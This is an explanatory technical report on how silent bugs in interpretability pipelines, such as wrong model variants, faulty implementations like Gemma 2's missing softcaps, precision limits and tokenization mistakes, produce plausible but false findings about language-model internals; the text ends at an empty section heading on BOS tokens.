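# Silent pipeline errors and false confidence in interpretability results

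## What is an interpretability pipeline, and why do its errors stay silent?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers usually run the network on some text, record the numbers it computes along the way (its activations), often change some of them, and draw a conclusion about what the network represents and which of its parts matter. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour among the field's goals.

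An interpretability pipeline is the chain of steps from loading a model and a text to stating a claim about the model's internals. Some mistakes in the chain stop the program with an error message, but a silent error lets it finish and return a plausible number. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) makes the same distinction for the libraries these pipelines run on. It separates crash bugs, which end in exceptions, hangs or memory errors, from silent bugs, which produce wrong outputs or wrong gradients, and holds that no universal test can reliably catch every silent bug.

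### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a favourite of interpretability researchers, has about 50,000 of them. The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in this case. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the arithmetic, which for layer $l$ comes to:

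$$a_l = \text{SelfAttention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Norm, short for normalization, rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters attention or the MLP. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

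The stream therefore has the same length at every layer, and the output of each attention block and MLP has that length too. A vector from layer 3 fits wherever a vector from layer 8 fits, so no program can tell them apart by their shape.

Much of the work on these vectors uses five methods. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. If it does well on new text, the activations carry information about the property, though the model may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each dictionary entry, or latent, stands for, often by looking at the texts that activate it most. The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate layer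 to show which tokens the model would favour if the computation ended there.

The remaining two methods alter the network while it runs. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another, say from "This movie was great" into "This movie was terrible", and measures how much the output changes. A large change suggests that part of the network is relevant to the difference between the sentences. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zeros or an average. The damage to the output is treated as a measure of how much the component mattered.

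### From model to claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GPT-2 small represents a sentence's sentiment by two thirds of the way through its layers. The researcher collects 1,000 one-sentence film reviews, half positive and half negative. A script loads the model's weights, uses a tokenizer to turn each review into token numbers, and runs the model on them. A hook, which is a piece of code attached to one part of the model, copies the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, and the script saves the copies as a table of 1,000 rows and 768 columns. The researcher fits a probe to predict sentiment from 800 of the rows and tests it on the other 200. The probe classifies, say, 88% of them correctly, and the researcher reports that GPT-2 small represents sentiment by layer 8.

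Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did a real version of this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They filled template sentences ("I thought this movie was…") from a pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, and used five methods to look for a sentiment direction. One was a standard probe, logistic regression, which computes $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$ from an activation vector $x$ and learned weights $w$. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 99.1% with the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, and is 0 when they are perpendicular.) A random direction had a similarity of 0.5% with either.

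Every step of such a script can go wrong loudly or quietly.

| Step | An error that stops the run | An error that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | The weights do not fit in the GPU's memory | The loader leaves one attention weight unfilled |
| Tokenize the text | A token number exceeds the size of the vocabulary | The script omits the BOS token, a special beginning-of-sequence token that many models need before the text |
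| Run the model | Reviews in one batch differ in length and nothing pads them | Dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, stays switched on |
| Read the activations | The hook asks for layer 12 in a list that runs from 0 to 11 | The hook copies the MLP's output instead of the residual stream |
| Save them | The disk is full | The script writes layer 7's vectors to a file named for layer 8 |
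| Analyse them | 1,000 vectors meet 999 labels | The script compares predictions and labels in mismatched shapes |
| State the claim | The plotting script cannot find the results file | The plotting script finds last week's results file |

Several of these silent errors resemble well-documented ones. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of why AI agents fail, lists five bugs in its own code. In one, the project's port of the open model OLMo-3 left an attention weight unfilled, and the activations at the last position were bit-for-bit identical across different prompts. According to the paper, probes on those activations "would have manufactured a conclusion". Another bug made the largest model run out of memory, which put no conclusion at risk.

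The MLP mix-up is a common enough worry that *Undercurrent* (2026), a library for running probes on live models, has a release test for it. The test passes only if two ways of reading the residual stream agree to within one part in a thousand. Reading the wrong vector gives an error about as large as the right vector itself, far above that limit. A software update can also introduce an error into a script that was correct when written. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that after version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a bare tensor instead of a tuple, which holds several items. Old code took item 0 of the tuple to get the activations, but item 0 of a bare tensor is only the first text in the batch. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

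The mismatched shapes in the analysis row produce an especially believable wrong answer. Suppose the 200 test predictions are in a column and the 200 labels are in a row. PyTorch, the usual library for neural networks, stretches both into a 200-by-200 grid and compares every prediction with every label. If half the labels are positive, each prediction matches exactly half of them. The "accuracy" is then 50% however good the probe is, and the researcher reports that layer 8 holds no information about sentiment. *torchtest2* (2026), a tool for testing PyTorch models, re-examined real bugs that included an accuracy computed on mismatched shapes like these.

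Of the 28 problems reported in that collection, 6 were questions rather than bugs, 13 raised an exception, and 9 were silent. Testing the model alone could not have caught six of the nine silent errors, which were in places like data shuffling. The sample is small and comes from people training networks rather than studying them. Like every such list, it also omits errors that nobody noticed. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from one research programme on how models refuse requests, and points out that the six could not include a failure that returned a plausible number and was never re-examined. The true share of silent errors is therefore probably higher than these lists suggest.

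### Why wrong results look right

Engineers who serve language models to users also face silent errors, but they can compare benchmark scores with a baseline. *Ekka* (2026) studies such errors in vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, and describes cases in which the text reads well but scores on standard benchmarks fall below the baseline. Interpretability usually has no such baseline. Nobody knows beforehand how well a probe should read sentiment from layer 8, so 79% looks as reasonable as 88%. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. Known answers exist mainly for toy networks whose weights somebody set by hand or compiled from a simple program. To check their direction against ordinary web text, Tigges and colleagues had GPT-4 label the tokens, with only a cursory human check of the labels.

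Even when the correct value is known, a check can miss an error if it sets only a lower or an upper limit. Reblitz-Richardson split the refusal signal in OLMo-3 into contributions from the model's parts. These should add up to the whole signal, so the ratio of their sum to the whole should be 1.0. The ratio was 3.05, but it passed the check because the check only required a value of at least 0.90.

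A hook that is off by one layer will often return nearly the same vectors, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and the addition is often small. Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B add little relative to what is already there. Even an addition a third as long as the stream and at right angles to it leaves a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+1/9}$, or about 0.95, between input and output. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found similarities above 95% between successive layers over a stretch of the network, for example layers 23 to 28. Cosine similarity can overstate the resemblance, though. Reblitz-Richardson found a single dimension carrying 59% of the variance in a Qwen model and 32% in a Llama model. If a few very large values persist from layer to layer, they can keep the cosine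 near 1 while the rest of the vector changes.

Token positions also carry overlapping information. In Pythia-2.8b, another open model, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token, and accuracy on film reviews fell by 38 points. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A script that reads a comma when its author meant to read an adjective would still find sentiment there. But small errors can still change a result. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a defect with a modest numerical effect reversed the central conclusion.

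Refitting hides much more. If a bug multiplies every activation vector $x$ by the same invertible matrix $A$, a probe with weights $(A^{T})^{-1}w$ gives exactly the predictions that $w$ gave before. Training will find those weights, or something close to them, so the bug can double the vectors, rotate them or scramble the order of their 768 entries and hardly change the probe's accuracy, as long as it does so consistently. Andrej Karpathy's essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) warns that a misconfigured network will "throw exceptions only if you're lucky", and gives examples from full-sized networks. If a programmer mirrors some training images but forgets to mirror their labels, the network learns to detect the mirrored images and flip its answer. If the code mixes up the examples within a batch, the network learns to ignore data from the other examples.

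The protection disappears when a researcher applies something fitted earlier, such as a downloaded sparse autoencoder or a probe from a previous project. Its weights cannot adjust to the wrong vectors, so performance can collapse. This is the better case, because researchers will investigate a collapse. It is worse when a probe learns from the wrong vectors, scores well in the paper, and fails later in a system that reads the right ones.

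Researchers tend to look for errors when a result isn't what they hoped to see. In *Fooling Ourselves*, the science journalist Regina Nuzzo (2015) describes how the statistician Andrew Gelman got the sign of a variable wrong in a published analysis of voting. An undergraduate found the error five years later while trying to replicate the work. Gelman explained that the results had seemed perfectly reasonable, whereas a ridiculous result would have prompted a search for the mistake. Nuzzo also reports a study of 165 experiments in three molecular biology laboratories. When results clashed with expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment in 88% of cases. They gave little or no scrutiny to results that agreed. An analysis of more than 250 psychology papers found that over a tenth of the p-values were wrong. Where the error changed whether a result counted as significant,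 more than 90% of the mistakes favoured what the researchers expected.

Those counts come from biology and psychology, but the habit isn't specific to those fields. Reblitz-Richardson published a 7- to 15-fold difference between late and early layers on a measure of fragility. The result had been reviewed many times in earlier working sessions without objection. A fresh reading after publication showed that most of the difference came from the larger scale of activations in late layers. With the scale equalized, the ratio fell to about 2.

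### Bugs, misleading methods and undisclosed choices

The fragility result was wrong, but the code behind it may have done what its author intended. Three kinds of failure are worth distinguishing because they require different fixes.

In an implementation error, the code doesn't do what the researcher intended, as when the hook copies the MLP's output. The researcher can fix the code and rerun it. With a misleading method, the code works as intended, but its results don't support the researcher's conclusion. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) tested property inference, a technique for predicting human-readable properties from a model's internal vectors, and found that it scored high even on random or corrupted features. Debugging can't fix this problem, so the researcher has to withdraw or narrow the claim. An undisclosed analysis choice is a decision that affects the result but that the researcher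 doesn't report. Sharkey and colleagues note that scores for how faithfully a circuit (a small subnetwork) reproduces a model's behaviour depend on how researchers carry out the intervention, so readers need to know whether "we ablated the component" means replacing it with zeros or with averages. Tigges and colleagues disclosed that they reported the best patching result across layers. Without that disclosure, readers would have taken the best layer for a typical one.

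This report is mainly about implementation errors. It also covers misleading methods and undisclosed choices where the same checks expose them, which happens fairly often. For example, a comparison with a randomized model can reveal a broken hook as well as an uninformative technique. These categories are not always easy to separate. The formula that gave 3.05 on OLMo-3 gives roughly 1.0 on Llama and Qwen, which apply their normalization at a different point in the layer, so code that is correct for those models becomes a bug when only the model name is changed to OLMo-3.

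## Is the model being studied the intended model, computed correctly?

A script usually picks its model with one line of text, such as "google/gemma-2-9b". That line can load a similar model instead of the one the researcher intended. It can also load the right weights into code whose arithmetic differs slightly from what the developers used in training. In both cases, the rest of the pipeline still runs on the resulting activations.

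### Close relatives of the right model

Developers release most open models in several variants. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned (or chat) model has also been trained on requests and answers. Quantized copies store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and outside users publish their own fine-tunes. These variants usually have the same number of layers and the same vector length, and their names may differ by two letters. On Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, a name alone loads the newest revision of the files, so the same script can load different settings a month later. Researchers can prevent this by also specifying the revision.

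The harm from studying the wrong variant of a model depends on the claim. Someone who studies refusals in a base model by mistake may be looking for a behaviour that only the chat model has. But the variants may be nearly interchangeable for claims about how a model represents ordinary text. The best evidence comes from researchers who mix variants on purpose. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take a lot of compute to train, so people would like to train one on the base model and reuse it on the chat model.

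In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and another on its chat version, then swapped them. They replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The chat version of Mistral-7B had a loss of 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with its own and 1.80 with the base model's. Replacing the activations with zeros gave 10.37. A small Qwen model behaved much like Mistral. But the loss of the first-generation Gemma 2B's chat version rose from 3.13 to 3.19 with its own SAE, and to 10.12 with the base model's. Kissane and colleagues found that the weights of the two Gemma versions were unusually far apart.

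Those figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely long activation vectors, mostly BOS tokens. Including them raises the mean squared error of the base SAE on Mistral's chat version from about 1,300 to about 724,000, but raises the loss only from 1.80 to 1.84. A researcher could therefore conclude that the transfer succeeded or that the SAE is broken, depending on which metric they checked.

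In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) applied ready-made SAEs for two base models to versions of those models fine-tuned for mathematics and Python code.

| Model the SAE was applied to | Loss added by the SAE | Variance explained | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.15 | 0.68 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics fine-tune | 0.16 | 0.58 | 90 |
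| Gemma 2B (base) | 0.51 | 0.97 | 54 |
| Gemma 2B, Python fine-tune | 4.21 | −10.27 | 85 |

A variance explained of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than eleven times what always guessing the average vector would give. Yet about 85 of the SAE's 16,384 latents were still active per token, which is a normal number. Anyone who skipped the reconstruction check would have found a list of active latents, each with a description written for the base model. For a typical Gemma latent, the correlation between its activity in the two models was only 0.39, against 0.96 for Mistral. About 10% of the Gemma latents still had correlations above 0.8, so the descriptions would sometimes have been right, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

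Some warning was visible in the activations, whose average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. This comparison takes little compute and can be run first, though two pairs of models aren't enough to establish a threshold. The Gemma comparison was also a harder test, because the Python model was trained from the chat version and so had gone through two rounds of further training.

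Gemma's failure seems specific to that generation of models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 and tested some of the base-model ones on the 9B chat version. These base-model SAEs increased the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version, but compared less well on the share of variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. If they are right, a base SAE will pass the loss test while missing the features needed to study chat behaviour.

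How well SAEs transfer also depends on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. SAEs transferred well at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23 but not at layer 27, the deepest. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, so their reassuring result may not hold in the deepest ones.

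There is less evidence on compressed copies. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half of the main attention and MLP weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to zero. They found that the original SAEs worked only slightly worse than SAEs trained on the pruned models. They did not test quantized models, which a researcher is more likely to load by accident.

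An SAE can also be trained on the right model but with the wrong kind of text. Researchers usually join unrelated documents and cut them into blocks of equal length. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead fed instruction-tuned models one complete conversation at a time, in each model's own chat format. On Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the resulting latents met their standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two versions of the block method. But they trained each SAE on only 41 million tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues used at least 4 billion, and the difference in quality may shrink with more data.

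Even a perfect transfer would show only that two variants have similar activations. Kissane and colleagues ask why the chat model refuses requests when the base model doesn't, if their residual streams are so alike. A finding about refusal, or any other behaviour that fine-tuning adds, needs a test on the fine-tuned model.

### The right weights, run by faulty code

Running a model requires code that specifies how to combine its weights, and several programs often contain separate versions of that code for the same model. Developers of serving software rewrite it for speed, and developers of interpretability libraries have rewritten it to add hooks. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, has a guide for contributors whose version of a model gives different results from Hugging Face's. The guide, *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, ranks the recurring causes by frequency but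 gives no counts.

First comes a wrong setting for rotary position embeddings, the usual way of telling a model how far apart two tokens are. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and their dot product is the attention score. Before taking the dot product, the model rotates each pair of entries in both vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position $p$:

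$$\theta_i(p) = p \cdot b^{-2i/d}$$

Here $i$ numbers the pairs, $d$ is the length of the query vector and $b$ is a fixed base. The score then depends on the difference between the two angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. Suppose a model trained with a base of 10,000 is run with a base of 500,000. For the pair halfway along the vector, a distance of 100 tokens should give a rotation of 1 radian but instead gives 0.14, which the model learned to associate with a distance of 14 tokens. Many long-context models also stretch the angles by a scaling factor, and code that ignores this factor causes the same kind of error. The queries and keys look right before the rotation, but the logits are wrong everywhere.

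The next cause is incorrect grouping of attention heads. Attention runs in parallel heads, and many models save memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several query heads. Gemma 2 9B has 16 query heads and 8 shared sets, so heads 0 and 1 use the first set. A wrong reshape can give the first set to heads 0 and 8 instead, while every array still has the right size.

A third error is omitting the embedding scale. Gemma models multiply each token's starting vector by the square root of its dimension, which is about 60 for the 9B model. Without that step, the residual stream starts out about 60 times too small. Normalization largely corrects the input to the first attention block, but the block then adds an output of the usual size to the tiny residual vector, so the output dominates the sum.

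An implementation may omit a model's softcaps, which limit how large scores can get. Without the softcap on attention scores, a head puts nearly all its weight on a single token.

Many of these errors begin when the new code doesn't read a setting in the model's configuration file. Inconsistent names can also cause errors. The small constant in the normalization formula is named "eps" in most models but "variance_epsilon" in Llama's code, so a loader that looks for "eps" won't find it.

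To locate an error, contributors run both versions on the same text and compare them stage by stage until they find the first disagreement. The TransformerLens guide recommends starting with a single token, then trying five to ten, then more, and notes that most bugs already appear with one. But a one-token test can't detect a wrong rotary base, a wrong attention scale or a missing attention softcap, all described above, because attention then has only one score, and the softmax of a single score is always 1. The guide's quick-check code uses only the BOS token, so contributors also need to test longer texts.

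### Gemma 2

Google's Gemma 2 models ran into two of these problems in the summer of 2024. According to the *Gemma 2 report* of June 2024, the models apply a softcap to the attention scores in every layer and another to the final logits:

$$\text{softcap}(x) = c \cdot \tanh(x/c)$$

The cap $c$ is 50 for attention and 30 for the final logits. Capping barely changes small values but compresses large ones so that they stay below $c$. With $c = 30$, a logit of 5 becomes 4.95, a logit of 20 becomes about 17.5 and a logit of 40 becomes about 26.1. The gap between the last two falls from 20 to 8.6. Because the softmax turns gaps into odds, this cuts the odds in favour of the higher-scoring token from about 485 million to 1 to about 5,500 to 1.

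The cap never changes the order of the tokens, because tanh is an increasing function. If code drops only the final cap, a model that always picks its top token still writes the same text, so reading its output will not reveal the fault. But researchers often measure the effect of activation patching as a change in the gap between two logits, and in this example that gap would be 2.3 times too large.

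A missing attention cap affects more of the model's computation, because it changes what information each token takes from the others. With a cap of 50, attention scores of 100 and 80 become about 48.2 and 46.1, so the head gives the first token about eight times the weight of the second. Without the cap, the second token gets almost no weight. This changes the activations in every later layer.

According to the report, Google removed the attention softcap from the Hugging Face and vLLM versions of Gemma 2 because the common fast attention routines did not support it. These routines, FlashAttention and PyTorch's built-in SDPA, process the attention scores in small blocks and never store the full table, so an extra step such as a softcap has to be built into the routine itself. Google disclosed the change, but only people who read that far into the report would have known that the usual way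 of loading Gemma 2 gave them a different computation.

lysandre, in *Default attention to eager implementation*, a pull request by a Hugging Face engineer, put most of the issues with Gemma 2 down to having the fast routines on by default. The change made "eager" attention, the plain step-by-step version, the default instead. Under the matching change for the chat model, *Default to 'eager' attention implementation*, a user asked whether quantized copies needed redoing. A member of Google's organization on the site thought it unlikely: without the softcap the user "would have had bad results" and would have noticed. Neither discussion includes a benchmark score or a sample of text from before and after the change, so the size of the damage is uncertain. The reassurance is also only good for people who read the model's output, which someone training a probe may never do. Version 4.42 of Hugging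 Face's transformers library did recommend eager attention in a warning, which a user called JaronTHU asked about, but the warning was about training the model.

The other Gemma 2 error was a wrong number in a configuration file. Models divide attention scores by the square root of a fixed scalar before the softmax. For the 9B model, the scalar should have been 256, the length of each head's vectors. The published file had 224, the length of the residual stream (3,584) divided by the number of heads (16). In many models these two values are equal. danielhanchen corrected the file on Hugging Face in *9B - query_pre_attn_scalar = 256 not 224* and pointed to a matching change in Google's code.

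The wrong scalar made every attention score too large by a factor of $\sqrt{256/224}$, or about 1.07, before the softcap. A token that should have had 148 times the weight of another would have had about 210 times. This error is far too small to produce gibberish, and the record of the fix lists no symptoms. The correct rule depends on the size of the model. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, switched to 256 for the 9B model on 14 July 2024, in Gerganov and Han's *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors*. A later change, *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3*, had to restore the division rule for the 27B model, where it is correct.

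Corrections to the original files do not reach the copies. AlexHung29629, in *query_pre_attn_scalar = 224?*, questioned a converted copy of the 9B model whose value didn't match the original's 256, and Dampfinchen, in *Fix query_pre_attn_scalar value*, had to make the same correction to a fine-tuned derivative. Andrei and slaren added both softcaps to llama.cpp on 29 June 2024 and turned off its flash attention for Gemma 2. But in December 2025, kitaekatt (2025) was still repairing Hugging Face's loader for GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, because it failed to pass on Gemma 2's softcaps. An early version of the repair looked for the settings under names that didn't match those in the files. A quantized copy can therefore differ from the original by much more than rounding.

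### Telling a bug from rounding

Two correct implementations of a model rarely produce exactly the same outputs, because computers round after every operation and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A parity test, which compares two implementations on the same input, therefore has to allow some difference, and it can miss a bug that changes the output by less than that.

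TransformerLens publishes how much its maintainers usually see its outputs differ from Hugging Face's. With 32-bit numbers (fp32) and eager attention, the largest difference is typically below 0.00005, and they treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious. With SDPA, the limit rises to 0.0005. In bf16, a 16-bit format that most large models run in, the noise floor is 0.01. A bug that shifts the outputs by 0.001 would therefore be noticeable in fp32 but not in bf16, so the maintainers tell contributors to run parity tests in fp32.

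These are absolute differences, and they don't carry over to every model. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two bf16 logits in that range either match exactly or differ by more than ten times the published floor.

Rerunning both versions in 64-bit precision (fp64) is a better way to tell rounding error from a bug. An fp32 number keeps 24 binary digits and an fp64 number keeps 53, so rounding errors shrink by a factor of about $2^{29}$, or 540 million. If the difference between two implementations falls by around eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding. If it stays about the same, there is a bug, because higher precision doesn't correct a wrong constant. Gemma's 224, for example, makes the scores 7% too large at any precision. The test takes little compute on a small model and a short text, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 560 gigabytes for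 its weights alone in fp64.

*Ekka*, the study of silent errors in serving software, uses a measure that needs no fp64. It compares the suspect program's error with the error that rounding alone causes in a trusted program:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

$X_T$ is the output of one component in the suspect program at low precision, $X_R$ is the trusted program's output at the same precision, and $Y_R$ is the trusted program's output at full precision. $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the suspect program is correct, its error should be about as large as the trusted program's, and $R$ should be near 1. In tests on three models, the median $R$ for correct components was between 0.86 and 1.09, and the 99th percentile never exceeded 1.41, which is below the cut-off of 1.5. In nine reproduced bugs, $R$ for the faulty component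 was between 3.13 and 1,094.

Rounding is often harmless. Lieberum and colleagues ran their SAEs and language models in bf16 instead of fp32 and saw a negligible change in the trade-off between sparsity and loss. But that result is an average over many tokens, and rounding can still do real damage in some places.

### Seventy silent errors in serving software

*Ekka* reports 90 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, found by searching their bug reports for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage" and reading the candidates by hand. It analyses the 70 that developers had already resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was fluent text with worse benchmark scores.

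They traced 30.6% of the causes to the serving framework's logic and 25.5% to the implementation of the model, which includes wrong architectures, parameters and chat templates. Another 24.5% were in kernels, the low-level routines that do the intensive arithmetic. The remaining 19.4% were precision problems in code with no logical mistake. (These percentages fit 98 labels exactly and cannot come from 70 errors, so some errors probably count under more than one cause.) The precision cases show a weakness in the fp64 test. In one of them, a running sum in bf16 accumulated so much rounding error that an embedding model's results no longer matched Hugging Face's. Rerunning it in fp64 would have removed the difference and suggested that nothing was wrong.

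Gemma 3 had a problem similar to Gemma 2's. Some of its layers use a sliding window, which limits them to recent tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30%. On a word problem about a food order, the faulty version worked through the prices in neat steps but answered $100 instead of $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

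*Ekka* automates this work with a tool of the same name. Language-model agents match up the corresponding parts of two programs and write code to put their activations into the same shape. The tool then looks for the first component after which $R$ stays high, since a single spike usually means the agents matched something badly. On 17 real bugs, it identified the right component in 80% of single attempts, and in 88% of cases when it had five attempts. On a subset of nine bugs, its single-attempt score was 84%, against 60% and 48% for two general-purpose coding agents. A diagnosis cost about $30. The tool also diagnosed four errors that were still open, including a missing BOS token that had lowered Gemma 3's mathematics scores, and the developers confirmed all four.

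The 80% calls for some caution because each attempt could name three suspects, and the researchers could reproduce only 12 of the study's 36 model and kernel errors for the benchmark. They left out the other 24 because of unusual hardware, very large models and other obstacles, and those errors may well be harder to diagnose. The method also works only when there is a trusted version to compare against and the bug shows up on every run.

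The categories are more useful for interpretability than the percentages, because vLLM and SGLang are built to serve users quickly, and many of their framework errors would never arise in a script that runs one text at a time. But errors in model code, kernels and precision can affect anyone who reads activations.

### Why TransformerLens went back to the original weights

For years, TransformerLens altered a model's weights as it loaded them. Its main class, HookedTransformer, folded part of the normalization into the neighbouring weights and centred other weights around zero. These changes preserve the model's predictions and simplify some analyses, but they alter its internal activations. TransformerLens 3 introduced a new default class, TransformerBridge. It leaves the Hugging Face weights unchanged, so logits and activations match Hugging Face's.

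Keeping the original weights makes bugs easier to find, as the debugging guide shows. When a library alters the weights, a mismatch in layer 5 could be a bug or an intended effect of the alteration. With the original weights, any mismatch larger than rounding error needs an explanation, and contributors can check each layer as well as the final output. Contributors first test the unaltered model. If it matches and the altered one doesn't, they switch the alterations on one at a time until the mismatch returns. The library now covers more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families, too many to check by intuition.

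Moving an older script to the new class can change the activations it gets from the same model and text. A probe or SAE fitted to the old activations then no longer matches the new ones. The library includes a compatibility mode that restores the old behaviour, but the user has to know to turn it on.

A library that matches Hugging Face also reproduces its mistakes. While the configuration file for Gemma 2 9B contained the incorrect value 224, a library that read the value from that file would have produced the same wrong results as Hugging Face at every layer, in both fp32 and fp64.

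## Does the model receive the tokens the researcher intended?

A parity test gives two implementations of a model the same token IDs, so it can't show whether those IDs were correct. Every ID in the vocabulary has a vector, so the model runs without an error even when the IDs are wrong. The table shows what common mistakes do to a short text.

| Error | Text | Intended tokens | Tokens the model gets |
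|---|---|---|---|
| BOS missing (Llama 3) | "test" | [128000, 1985] | [1985] |
| BOS doubled (Llama 3) | "test" | [128000, 1985] | [128000, 128000, 1985] |
| Chat template omitted | "Hi" | [BOS, user, Hi, end, assistant] | [BOS, Hi] |
| Chat template applied twice | "Hi" | [BOS, user, Hi, end, assistant] | [BOS, user, BOS, user, Hi, end, assistant, end, assistant] |
| Leading space lost (GPT-2) | " hello" | [23748] | [31373] |
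| Another model's tokenizer (SmolLM2's on Llama 3) | "test" | [128000, 1985] | [2129] |
| Text lower-cased (GPT-2) | "Hello" | [15496] | [31373] |
| Unicode form changed | "é" | [195, 169] | [101, 204, 129] |

In the template rows, words stand in for the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The last row lists bytes, which tokenizers like GPT-2's use to build tokens.

### Words that become other tokens

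GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the word, so " hello" and "hello" have different token IDs and separately learned vectors. A script that splits a sentence at the spaces and tokenizes each word separately gets the wrong version of nearly every word. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a copy of the library's main source file, warns that joined prompts may not tokenize as the sum of their parts. A stray space at the end of a prompt is also a problem, because "The capital of France is " ends in a token for a lone space, and adding " Paris" would put two spaces in a row.

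Line breaks can disappear too. In an example from *Tokenization Gotchas*, the training data for a chat model contained the tokens [6504, 13, 32001], but the server that later ran the model produced [6504, 32001]. The missing token, 13, was a newline. Decoding the tokens back into text just before running the model reveals this kind of error.

Using a related model's tokenizer can change every token in the input. In *Is there no BOS token?*, viktoroo compared Llama 3 with SmolLM2, a small model built on Llama's architecture. The table shows how each tokenizes "test". SmolLM2's token 2129 is also valid in Llama 3's much larger vocabulary, but it stands for a different string. Giving Llama 3's tokens to SmolLM2 causes an obvious error, because SmolLM2 has no token 128000. The risk is greater with more closely related models. If a chat model shares its base model's vocabulary except for a few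 added markers, the base tokenizer encodes every word correctly and splits only the markers into ordinary tokens.

A tokenizer's name is weak evidence of whether the model receives the intended tokens. In *The input starts with the token … repeated twice*, Gya123 noticed that a Qwen-based model's configuration named a Llama tokenizer class, but found that this tokenizer gave the same results as Qwen's.

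Text normalization changes the characters before the tokenizer splits them. "Uncased" BERT models lower-case everything, so "US" and "us" become the same token. This is correct for those models, which learned from lower-case text. Lower-casing becomes an error when a researcher reuses a cleaning script written for them to prepare text for a model that distinguishes case. A probe trained on lower-cased reviews may do worse on ordinary ones, and the researcher may attribute the drop to the model.

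Unicode differences are harder to spot. An "é" can be one character or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look the same on screen. Some tokenizers convert one form to the other and, under a stricter setting, also turn "x²" into "x2". These conversions can change the length of a text, so a script that finds a word by counting characters in the original may pick a neighbouring token.

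### Missing and doubled BOS tokens

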